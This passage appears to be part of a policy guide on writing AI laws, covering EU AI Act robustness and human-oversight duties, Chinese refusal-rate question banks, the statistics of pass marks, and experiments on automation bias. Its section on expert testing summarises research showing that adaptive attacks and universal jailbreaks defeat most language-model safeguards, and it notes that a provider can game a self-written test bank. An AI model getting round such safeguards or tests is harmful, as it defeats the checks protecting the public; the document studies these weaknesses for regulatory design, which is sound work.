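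The cybersecurity part covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. The attacks it names include tampering with training data or with components that somebody else trained, and designing an input so that the model makes a mistake. An applicant who doctors a scanned payslip so that the software misreads it is clearly a third party, but a bank employee who enters a different job title to raise the score and meet a sales target probably isn't. The general duty of resilience mentions errors from interaction with people, so it may cover the employee, but a drafter who is worried about insiders should name them.

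### The objection about cost

Kretschmer and colleagues also criticised the draft of Article 15. They argued that data goes stale because society changes and people alter their behaviour to get a better result from the model. To keep performance consistent, a provider has to collect new data and retrain the model, which can be expensive if the model is large. In their view, the article "does not reflect key economic trade-offs", and a law that effectively demands perfect data could discourage firms from investing in AI.

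The enacted text partly addresses this. The level of robustness has to be "appropriate", and security measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. The quality management system required by Article 17 must be proportionate to the provider's size, although small providers must still achieve the necessary level of protection. Legislators also softened the draft's requirement for error-free and complete data, which Kretschmer and colleagues had rightly called unrealistic. The final Article 10 requires such data "to the best extent possible".

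Another reply follows from their own point that retraining may be socially desirable even when it costs the firm more than the firm gains. That is a standard reason for a legal duty. Suppose retraining once a year costs a credit vendor €300,000 and prevents 200 wrongful refusals, each of which costs the applicant €2,000. The public gains €400,000, but the vendor gains little, so it may not retrain without a duty.

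Part of the objection still holds in the same example. Monthly retraining might cost €3.6 million and prevent 250 wrongful refusals, with the extra 50 refusals prevented costing €66,000 each. An "appropriate" level surely does not require that spending, but "as resilient as possible" could, and Article 15 contains no rule for weighing the two phrases. Kretschmer and colleagues observe that random errors in the data matter less if the system only makes recommendations to a person. A regulator could reasonably take this into account, provided somebody had checked that the person does catch the errors.

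### Which standards exist

Technical standards are supposed to define "appropriate" in terms a provider can test. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to conform, so the authority has to prove that the provider broke the rule.

The first such standard is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory changes, records that the European standards bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that it became applicable on 14 October, once the Commission published its reference.

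EN 18286 changes little for robustness. It supports Article 17 of the EU AI Act, which requires written procedures for designing, testing and correcting a system, including how often the provider will test it. A vendor could follow every procedure, record every result and still sell software that wrongly refuses seven in ten applicants. The presumption of conformity would cover the vendor's quality management system, but not whether the software's accuracy was appropriate.

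The standards that would settle that are at much earlier stages. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité, listed human oversight and cybersecurity among the drafts under development in July. The cybersecurity draft went out for comment in May and is due for publication in January 2027, according to iTeh's *prEN 18282* page. Accuracy and robustness are further behind. DIN, the German standards institute, lists robustness in its *AI trustworthiness framework* as a separate project begun on 4 August 2026, and gives the same starting date for accuracy.

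| Subject | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Harmonised since October 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | EN 18282 | Draft, out for comment from May 2026 |
| Human oversight | EN 18229, part 3 | Draft |
| Accuracy | EN 18229, part 4 | Separate project from August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229, part 5 | Separate project from August 2026 |

The duties for systems such as credit scoring begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months after the robustness project began. EN 18286 took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. At that pace, the standards bodies would have to adopt the robustness standard by about the start of September 2027 for it to take effect in time, and they have already missed two deadlines for the whole set of standards.

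### What a provider can rely on meanwhile

Standards are voluntary, but Article 17 requires a provider that does not follow them to write down what it will do instead. It might use an international standard, such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series on the robustness of neural networks, which Portail Qualité lists as published. This would be useful evidence, but it would not create a presumption of conformity. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, on AI management, would not create one either, because the European Commission considers that standard's goals and definitions out of line with the Act.

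Providers have two simpler ways to show that a system meets the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15. A certificate under a recognised EU cybersecurity scheme creates a presumption that the system meets them, to the extent that the certificate covers them. Under a provision the Omnibus added to the Act, a high-risk system also counts as meeting them if it meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products. Both routes cover only cybersecurity, so they don't help a provider show, for example, that a credit score is accurate.

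If the standards bodies miss their deadline and no standard is likely within a reasonable time, the Commission may adopt "common specifications", which create the same presumption. A provider that departs from them must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. The Commission must repeal a specification once it accepts a harmonised standard on the same point, so providers might have to adapt twice within a few years. Even so, a provisional specification for robustness would probably be better than leaving each provider to guess what is required.

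The lack of standards changes who must assess some systems. A provider of biometric identification software that cannot use a harmonised standard or common specification must bring in a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to assess products. Providers of credit-scoring or recruitment software assess their own systems whether or not standards exist. According to Osborne Clarke's text, the Commission may later extend outside assessment to these systems, after considering how well self-assessment works. Until then, the first outsider to examine a provider's accuracy figures may be an authority investigating a complaint.

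### China's question banks

China has gone much further in turning output rules into tests with numerical pass marks. The 2024 technical document that lists 31 content risks also sets out a test procedure. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 and kept the main pass marks. The standard is formally a recommendation, but companies must register a chatbot before offering it to the Chinese public, and regulators look at the test results.

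The provider builds three banks of questions, draws random samples from them and puts the questions to its model:

| Bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

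Human reviewers, a keyword search and a classifier (a model trained to sort text into categories) each check a sample of answers to the first bank's questions, and each check has to reach 90%. The second bank focuses on political content and discrimination.

The third bank tests for wrongful refusals. It is the most interesting one for drafters in other jurisdictions, because neither the EU nor Minnesota penalises such refusals. Without it, a model could pass the second test by refusing everything. Its questions cover subjects that a cautious provider would be tempted to block, such as gender, health, and China's political system, history, ethnic groups and religious beliefs, so a model that declines every question about Chinese history should fail.

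The ceiling limits overblocking only on questions the provider thinks the model should answer. The provider writes the test questions and can fill the bank with safe ones about dynasties and festivals. If the bank has no question about a famine, the model can refuse every question about it without affecting the test result. The test would be harder to game if an outside body wrote the questions and kept them secret, but a category such as harming the national image would still be vague.

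### What a pass mark guarantees

If a chatbot provider puts 500 forbidden questions to its model and the model answers 25 of them, the failure rate is 5%, which would just meet a 95% refusal requirement. Because the 500 questions are a sample, the true rate could be different, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3.4% to 7.3%.

Suppose users make one million unlawful requests a year, and these resemble the test questions. A 5% failure rate would produce 50,000 unlawful outputs, with a plausible range of 34,000 to 73,000 based on the interval. If the number of users doubled, so would the number of unlawful outputs. The model would still pass because the pass mark limits only the failure rate, even though the harm to the public depends on the total number of unlawful outputs.

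A small sample also lets some bad systems through. In a test of 300 questions with a 95% pass mark, a model can fail 15 questions and still pass. A model whose true failure rate is 7% has about a 10% chance of passing by luck. If the provider may retest it on new samples, the chance of passing at least once in five attempts rises to about 40%. A rule with a pass mark should therefore require the provider to report every attempt.

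A model can also pass on its average score while failing badly on one kind of risk. China's second question bank covers 17 kinds of risk, so a sample of 300 contains roughly 18 questions about each. A model could answer 15 of the 18 questions on one risk and still pass if it refused everything else. This would be unacceptable for a rule about dangerous chemicals, because the model might reliably refuse to discuss tear gas but explain how to make a nerve agent. The drafter can set a separate pass mark for each category and make it stricter where the harm is worse.

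Testers need many questions to show that a model's failure rate is very low. If a model refuses all of 3,000 questions, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.1%. At that rate, one million unlawful requests could still produce up to 1,000 unlawful outputs. To be equally confident of fewer than 100, the tester would need about 30,000 questions without a single failure. Computers can easily ask that many questions, but somebody has to write them and make sure that they differ in more than wording.

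All these figures apply only if users ask the same sort of questions as the testers. People who badly want a forbidden output try different requests until one works, then use it repeatedly and often share it with others. For them the failure rate may be close to 100%, whatever the model scored in the test.

### How safeguards hold up against experts

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested this problem directly in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They attacked 12 published defences for language models, using methods adapted to each one. Most of the defences had been reported to stop almost all attacks, but most failed more than 90% of the time against the adapted attacks. The original tests had mostly used fixed collections of known attacks, which is also how a question bank works. A good score on a fixed test was therefore poor evidence that a defence would resist someone who could study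 it and adjust.

Other results show that developers can make attacks much harder. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that its experts had found universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of forbidden requests, in every system they had tested. But for biological misuse, they needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

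Seven hours is a short time for a determined group with the right skills, and a jailbreak may spread quickly once somebody finds it. Safeguards that take that long to break would still stop most casual users. The amount of effort experts need to break the safeguards may also be a more informative measure than a refusal rate. A law could require a provider to give skilled testers a minimum number of hours and to report what the testers achieved.

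Anthropic, an AI company, has tested classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for information about chemical, biological and similar weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues ran 10,000 automatically written attacks against a model. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised the refusal rate for ordinary users' requests by only 0.38 percentage points, but they added about 24% to the cost of running the model. When Anthropic later invited the public to attack a demonstration version for a week, four people got through every level, one of them with a universal jailbreak.

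Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) describes a cheaper successor to the company's earlier classifiers. It added about 1% to running costs and wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary requests. Testers spent 1,700 hours on it and found one serious weakness. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and only against a narrow group of dangers, so the result may not carry over to fake nudes or hate speech, where the line between lawful and unlawful is different.

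A safeguard that was expensive in 2025 was cheap a year later, so a duty tied to the state of the art can become stricter without costing more to meet. This change also means a provider should not treat a test from the previous year as proof that its safeguards are still adequate.

### Tests under the general-purpose AI code

The EU has separate expectations for the models underneath many of these products. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet the Act's duties. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it agree to examine at least four dangers:

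- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- help with serious cyberattacks
- loss of human control over the model
- harmful manipulation of people on a large scale

Under the code, developers should go beyond a bank of questions and try to bring out what the model can do, matching the skill and resources of the people likely to misuse it. They should test whether safeguards hold against jailbreaks and against further training that tries to remove them. They should use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one that has already proved safe enough or they cannot find anyone qualified. Developers include the results in a report to the Commission's AI Office.

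These requirements fit the evidence from expert testing better than a fixed refusal rate does. Their weakness is that the code sets no common pass mark. Each company defines in advance how much risk it will accept, then judges whether its model is within that limit, so two companies could get the same test results and make opposite decisions about release. The AI Office can challenge those judgments, but it needs enough expertise to argue with the people who built the model.

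The four dangers do not include intimate deepfakes, so a company could follow this part of the code and still have an image tool that breaks the ban in Article 5. Signing the code also gives less legal protection than following a harmonised standard would. The European Parliament's briefing notes that only standards create a presumption of conformity, and that by October 2026 the Commission had not asked anyone to write one for general-purpose models.

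## Writing a duty of human oversight

If a statute requires only that "a person must supervise the system", a bank could give the job to a trainee who has no power to change a refusal, or to a manager who sees only monthly totals. The drafter therefore has to specify who oversees the system, what that person must be able to do, what the provider builds in, what the deployer supplies, and how anyone can check the result. The AI Act divides these matters between Article 14, which covers how providers must design high-risk systems, and Article 26, which covers how deployers must use them.

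### Who oversees

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to give them the support they need. Otherwise it leaves the deployer free to organise its own staff. To oversee its lending software, a bank could choose a loan officer, who is more likely to see that parental leave explains a low income, or a specialist in how such software fails, who is more likely to notice that it has started misreading scanned payslips. If the law requires only "a competent person", the bank can pick whichever is cheaper.

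Article 14 requires checks by two people only for software that identifies people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, though authorities in those areas are among the most likely users of the software.

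A second overseer does not always add a second check, because each may leave a problem to the other. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) identified this risk in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, using the example of a hiring tool with two officially appointed overseers. A drafter who wants two overseers should give each a separate job.

### What the overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables its overseers, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

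1. Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice anomalies. A loan officer might need to know that the software handles salaried applicants well and self-employed ones badly.
2. Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it is wrong.
3. Interpret the output correctly. A score of 540 might mean a one-in-five chance of default, or only that most applicants score higher.
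4. Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
5. Intervene, or interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The second item is the weakest, because a person can be aware of a bias and still have it. A bank could claim to meet it by showing its officers one slide about automation bias. The item also omits the opposite error, in which people override correct outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, 2024).

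The fifth item depends on the task. A bank can stop its scoring software and let applications wait until it is fixed. Gaube and colleagues also looked at air traffic control, where aircraft in flight can't wait for engineers to fix the software. A stop button there leads to a safe state only if the controllers can still do the work without the system, so the deployer has to make sure they keep practising that.

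Sterz and colleagues approach the question from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. In their account, an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives only a "pseudo-option", and so does a workplace that ignores objections by default.
- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it. They need not know everything.
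- **Self-control.** The overseer can choose an action and carry it through. If watching a fleet of driverless cars is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander, the job itself defeats this condition.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer actually wants to reduce the risk.

Article 14 covers power and knowledge fairly well, and its warning about automation bias touches on self-control, but it doesn't address intentions. If a bank pays its officers a bonus for each file they close, and an override takes ten minutes longer than an acceptance, an officer may have all five abilities Article 14 lists and still lose money by using them. A drafter could address this by forbidding targets or pay schemes that penalise overrides.

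Sterz and colleagues also argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome. A hospital or bank therefore can't fairly blame an overseer it gave no real power or information. Gaube and colleagues note that overseers can become scapegoats for the failures of designers and organisations.

The account is hard to enforce because it requires "sufficient" power and knowledge, and if an overseer misses an error, one can always conclude afterwards that their knowledge was insufficient. The four conditions are a good guide to designing the overseer's job, but an inspector would still need another way to tell whether the overseer catches errors.

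### What the provider builds in

Article 14 allows a provider to use "either one or both" of two kinds of oversight measure. It can build a measure into the system, where technically feasible, or specify one for the deployer to carry out. A credit-scoring vendor might build a screen that shows which facts lowered a score and lets the officer change the result. It might instead write in the manual that an officer should read every refusal close to the threshold, which costs far less than building a good screen. But measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an authority has some basis for objecting to a provider that relies on the manual alone.

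Colorado, whose new law on automated decisions takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes into more detail about the manual. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) calls for developers to provide instructions for analysing results in aggregate, reviewing a single output, and finding the main factors behind it. These instructions would help a loan officer assess an unusual applicant or investigate a suspicious pattern. However, under the draft, developers "should" provide these instructions, but they "must" describe the decisions a system is meant for.

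The interface people are given affects how they oversee an AI system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they focused on borderline grades or on the kinds of mistake the AI tended to make.

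They also wanted a clear idea of their role, some insight into how the AI reached its grades, a real contribution to make, and contact with other overseers. The workshops were small and recorded people's experiences, so they don't show that overseers catch more errors with a better screen. But they suggest that a provider should help overseers find the doubtful cases instead of giving them a long alphabetical list.

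### What the deployer supplies

Authority is the easiest of Article 26's requirements to undermine. If an officer can accept a refusal with one click but needs a manager's signature to reverse it, the officer has formal authority but a strong reason not to use it. A drafter could require the same number of approvals to accept a refusal as to reverse it.

Neither article mentions time, so a bank could assign one officer more refusals than anyone could read in a day. "Necessary support" might cover extra staff, but a minimum time for each file or a maximum daily caseload would be clearer.

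Training now has two standards. One is the general duty on AI literacy, which since the Digital Omnibus requires only supportive measures. The European Parliament and Council explain in the preamble that a strict duty did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller firms in particular. They want the Commission and member states to offer training and information.

Article 26 separately imposes a stricter duty to use trained overseers for high-risk systems, but it will not apply to credit scoring until December 2027. Until then, the softened duty is the only training rule in the Act that applies to the loan officer, and a bank could probably meet it by offering a short online course.

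### Human review after the decision

Article 14 puts a person beside the system while it runs. Other laws let the affected person ask for one afterwards.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply if a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

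Because the article covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, a lender might try to escape it by having a clerk approve whatever the computer recommends. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made a related workaround harder in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it, so an agency can't avoid the article just by leaving the final step to somebody else.

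Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that never took effect, and Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that materially influences important decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that a pending lawsuit by xAI could delay the start, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave the start date as 1 January 2027.

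The statute defines "meaningful human review" more concretely than Article 14 defines oversight. The reviewer must:

- have authority to approve, modify or override the decision
- consider relevant primary evidence that is available
- have training in how to conduct the review
- not default to the system's output
- have enough information to understand the output's purpose, limits, types of input and principal factors

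The requirement to consider primary evidence is especially useful because the score and the list of reasons both come from the software being checked. An officer who opens the payslips can find out whether the software misread them.

The right to this review is much weaker than the definition. A person can ask for a review only after an adverse outcome, and the deployer must offer one only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Suppose a bank wrongly refuses 200 people and one in ten of them asks for a review. Even a perfect reviewer could help only 20. But those 20 can explain what the file left out, and the bank doesn't have to pay to have every refusal reread. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, adds that many industries are exempt and that individuals cannot sue. Only the state's Attorney General can enforce the law.

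The Attorney General must also write detailed rules by the day the duties begin. According to the law firm Seyfarth, the August draft would make human review a staffed, documented process, with an independent reviewer where feasible. The draft would also require a bank that tells someone about an adverse decision to describe any human reviewer's role in it.

The department published a revised draft on 6 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for twelve months to comply once the rules are final, or else a grace period or staged dates. The state had promised only that it would at first concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". The complaint about timing is fair, because a company can hardly train independent reviewers in a few weeks.

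South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's approach. Operators of "high-impact" AI, which includes systems for hiring and loan screening, must provide for human management and supervision. The statute also requires risk management, explanation, user protection and record-keeping, but has no equivalent of the five abilities in Article 14.

| Law | When a person acts | Main gap | Status in December 2026 |
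|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | While the system is in use | No minimum time or maximum caseload | Not yet in application |
| GDPR, Article 22 | On request, after certain solely automated decisions | Disputes over what "solely" means | In force |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | On request, after an adverse outcome | Only where commercially reasonable | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | While the system is in use | Little detail on the overseer's abilities | In force |

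A drafter can combine the two approaches. For lending, an officer could read the borderline refusals before they go out, and every other refused applicant could ask for a review.

### A plan for a hospital triage tool

Gaube and colleagues offer a template for turning a general duty of oversight into a plan. They separate the task the AI system helps with from oversight of that task, and divide oversight into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs, systemic oversight looks for patterns across many outputs, and compliance oversight enforces the law and contracts. In each layer, someone monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do and intervenes.

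One of their examples is a tool that reads CT scans of the head. Suppose a hospital uses such a tool for triage, so that it moves scans with a suspected bleed to the top of the radiologist's list. The hospital's plan, adapted from their example, might look like this:

| | Each scan | Patterns across scans | Legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer | Radiologist on duty | Senior radiologist and clinical safety officer | Compliance officer |
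| Monitors | The scan, the tool's marks and the patient's history | Missed bleeds, false alarms, overrides and delays, every month | Audits and incident reports, every quarter |
| Assesses | Could following the tool harm this patient? | Does the fault recur, or affect one scanner or patient group? | Is the hospital using the tool outside its approved purpose? |
| Decides | Own judgment, with a second opinion if unsure | Agreed limits on missed bleeds | Legal and contractual rules |
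| Intervenes | Overrides the tool and alerts the stroke team | Suspends the tool for the affected patients and tells the vendor | Orders retraining or withdraws the tool |

Filling in the table exposes problems that the phrase "a radiologist supervises the tool" would hide. When the tool misses a bleed, it sends that patient to the back of the queue, and the delay can do harm even though the radiologist eventually reads every scan. If each scan takes ten minutes, the radiologist starts the fifth one in the queue after 40 minutes and the sixth after 50. A hospital that wants nobody to wait more than 45 minutes needs a second radiologist on call whenever more than five scans are waiting.

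The radiologist also has to know why a scan has no mark. Gaube and colleagues note that an image may never reach the AI server. If the screen looks the same for "no bleed found" and "not analysed", the radiologist may wrongly assume that the AI checked the scan and found no bleed. The provider can fix this by showing a separate warning when a scan has not been analysed.

The monthly review needs a limit on misses, set in advance. Suppose the hospital sees 60 bleeds a month and the tool normally misses three. By chance alone, it would miss eight or more in only about 1% of months, so eight misses are a good reason to suspend it. A limit of six would catch a real decline sooner but would cause a false alarm about once a year. The senior radiologist needs the authority to suspend the tool without waiting for the vendor to agree.

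People who helped write the framework filled in its template for four fields, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery. These examples show that experts can use the template and that it reveals gaps, but not yet that hospitals with such a plan harm fewer patients.

### How to show compliance

An inspector could check the hospital's plan in two ways, and Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, explain why neither is satisfactory. The easier way is a checklist, which might ask whether the hospital has told the overseer about automation bias, trained them, and provided a stop button. A hospital could answer yes to everything while its radiologists accepted every mistake the tool made. Adding items, such as the overseer's qualifications or the length of a shift, doesn't solve the problem, because the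 list could go on forever.

The expensive way is to test whether people catch errors, which many experiments have studied. A bank could give a loan officer 400 test files, with mistakes planted in 40 of the software's recommendations. At ten minutes a file, this would take about 67 hours. If the officer caught 28 of the 40 mistakes, the catch rate would be 70%, but with so few mistakes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. The bank would also have to count how often the officer overrode correct recommendations, because an officer who rejected every recommendation would catch all 40 mistakes.

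There is no agreement on whether 70% is a pass. It might be good enough for a decision on a small loan that the customer can appeal, and far too low for reading a brain scan. Langer and colleagues add that results from one workplace may not carry over to another, and that it is unclear whether a deployer should repeat the test after each software update or change of staff. Small firms may have nobody who can run such a study.

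Some errors are also hard to plant. A tester can mistype an applicant's income and see whether the officer notices. Planting an unfair recommendation is much harder, because experts disagree about what fairness means and some of its definitions contradict each other.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, for example by starting with a checklist and testing people when the answers leave doubt. This would save money, but a hospital with good paperwork and inattentive staff might never be tested. For serious risks, the law could require a small test every year, whatever the checklist shows.

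They also warn that without concrete standards, "virtually any implementation could be considered compliant", especially if the organisation explains its choices only after something has gone wrong. A law can limit this by making the deployer write down its target before using the system. If a bank has promised that its officers will catch 80% of planted mistakes and they catch only half, an authority has a definite target to enforce. A bank could promise very little, so the authority would need the power to reject a target that was too low.

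Both methods depend on records. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them, while Colorado requires records that demonstrate compliance to be kept for at least three years after each decision. If an applicant complains after nine months, a European bank may already have deleted the logs. A useful record would show the software's recommendation, the officer's decision, and which documents the officer opened. The list of opened documents would help to show whether the officer considered the primary evidence. The time spent on a file is less informative, since an officer can leave it open without reading it.

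## What experiments show about human overseers

An overseer can have the authority, training and time to overrule a system and still do it badly. Green (2021) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that this usually happens. Green surveyed 41 policy documents on government algorithms, 23 of them bills or enacted laws, and compared their provisions for human oversight with research on how people behave.

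### Green's two objections

The first objection to human oversight is that people cannot do it well enough. They find it hard to tell when an algorithm is right, so they follow some bad recommendations and reject some good ones. London police officers who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often made the opposite mistake by overriding recommendations to release defendants before trial. They also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

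Racial disparities in how judges use risk scores can stay hidden for years. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) describes judges in Virginia whose sentences for people with identical risk scores differed along racial lines. The judges did not have to record their reasons in a form that others could check, so researchers found the pattern only later, when they analysed many sentences together.

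Green thinks the difficulty is built into the job. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the agency's staff, and then asks the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes. Judging a prediction can also be harder than making one.

The second objection is that a promise of oversight helps justify the use of faulty systems. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they kept their discretion over the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so one that can't change any is useless. If the court doubted the tool's accuracy, it should have kept the tool out of sentencing until the accuracy improved.

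Green would require an agency to justify an algorithm in writing before using it, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then to obtain public approval. He would ban some uses, such as facial recognition by the police, because even a perfect overseer would only make an unjust system look respectable.

By "human oversight" Green means a person's judgment at the moment of a single decision, so his evidence does not cover a manager who looks for patterns across decisions every month. He also cites a counterexample, a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, whose users overrode many of its errors. Even if overseers make mistakes, a legislator still needs to know whether decisions are better with them than without them.

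### Forty clinicians and 200 knee scans

In *Artificial intelligence suppression as a strategy to mitigate artificial intelligence automation bias* (2023), Wang, Ding and colleagues asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament, a common knee injury, on 200 MRI scans. Each clinician read all the scans in two rounds, two weeks apart, once with an AI system's diagnosis and once without. The researchers chose at random who had the AI first.

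The clinicians' average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4% with the AI, and their time per scan fell from 14.0 seconds to 9.4. They still made 290 mistakes in 8,000 readings. In 132 of these, or 45.5%, the AI was wrong and the clinician had read the same scan correctly without it. The researchers attributed those mistakes to automation bias.

The AI cut the total number of mistakes from about 1,020 to 290, correcting clinicians 833 times and misleading them 132 times. The 45.5% figure is easy to misread as a failure rate. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites it as an example of Article 14 failing but doesn't mention the drop in total mistakes.

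Wrong AI advice still biased clinicians. Clinicians who could read a scan correctly alone got it wrong with help 24% of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with about 0.4% when it was right. Clinicians sometimes read a scan differently the second time for no particular reason, but that explains little of the gap. Part of it may arise because the AI tends to fail on difficult scans.

Experience helped but did not solve the problem. The nine specialists made only 33 mistakes with the AI, but 14 of those fitted the same pattern. The researchers interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all of them denied that the AI had misled them. An inspector would therefore learn very little from just asking overseers whether they think independently.

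The test was artificial because the clinicians looked for only one injury and were not responsible for any patients. Two people who helped build the AI model and write the study worked for a medical AI company.

In a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the experiment shows how people respond to advice they have learned to trust, but provides little evidence of how often a real product would mislead them.

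### Hits, misses and false alarms

To find out whether an overseer is worth having, one has to count what happens to the right outputs as well as the wrong ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out a signal from background noise, provides a way to do this. The signal here is an error by the AI system, and there are four possible results:

| | The output is wrong | The output is right |
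|---|---|---|
| Overseer overrides it | Hit | False alarm |
| Overseer accepts it | Miss | Correct rejection |

("Correct rejection" means that the overseer rightly rejects the idea that something is wrong.)

Imagine a bank whose software makes 10,000 loan decisions a year and gets 2% of them wrong. Without an overseer, there are 200 errors. A loan officer reviews every decision and overrides 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones:

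- The officer corrects 120 of the 200 wrong decisions and misses 80.
- The officer also overrides 980 of the 9,800 right decisions, and each of these becomes a new error.
- The bank now makes 80 + 980 = 1,060 errors, more than five times as many as before.

The officer looks quite good at spotting errors, but the bank would still do better without the review. Right decisions outnumber wrong ones by 49 to one, so even with a modest rate of false alarms, the officer flags more right decisions than wrong ones.

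The break-even point is easy to derive. Call the system's error rate *e*, the overseer's hit rate *h* and the false-alarm rate *f*. Out of *N* decisions, the overseer removes *N* × *e* × *h* errors and adds *N* × (1 − *e*) × *f*. Oversight reduces the total only if the first number is larger, which means:

*f* < *h* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

With these figures, the limit is 0.6 × 0.02 / 0.98, or about 1.2%. If the officer overrides more than 120 right decisions a year, the review does more harm than good. Even an officer who caught every error would do net harm by overriding more than about 2% of the right decisions. The limit falls as the software improves. If the software were wrong only 0.5% of the time, an officer who catches 60% of errors would do net harm by overriding more than about one right decision in 330.

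This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. The officer corrects 120 errors and creates 980, so the review is worthwhile if each corrected error matters more than about eight times as much as each new one. That could easily be true in a hospital, where a missed bleed may kill a patient and a false alarm may take up ten minutes of a radiologist's time. A drafter can also reduce the harm from false alarms. If the loan officer could only refer doubtful cases to a colleague for a fuller check, a false alarm would waste some of the colleague's time but would not immediately change a good decision.

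### Caution and skill

Could the bank solve the problem by telling the officer to override less often? Signal detection theory separates two things that affect the result. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and the criterion is how much evidence they want before they act. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formula for sensitivity:

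*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts each rate into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The loan officer's sensitivity is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. Someone who only guessed would score zero.

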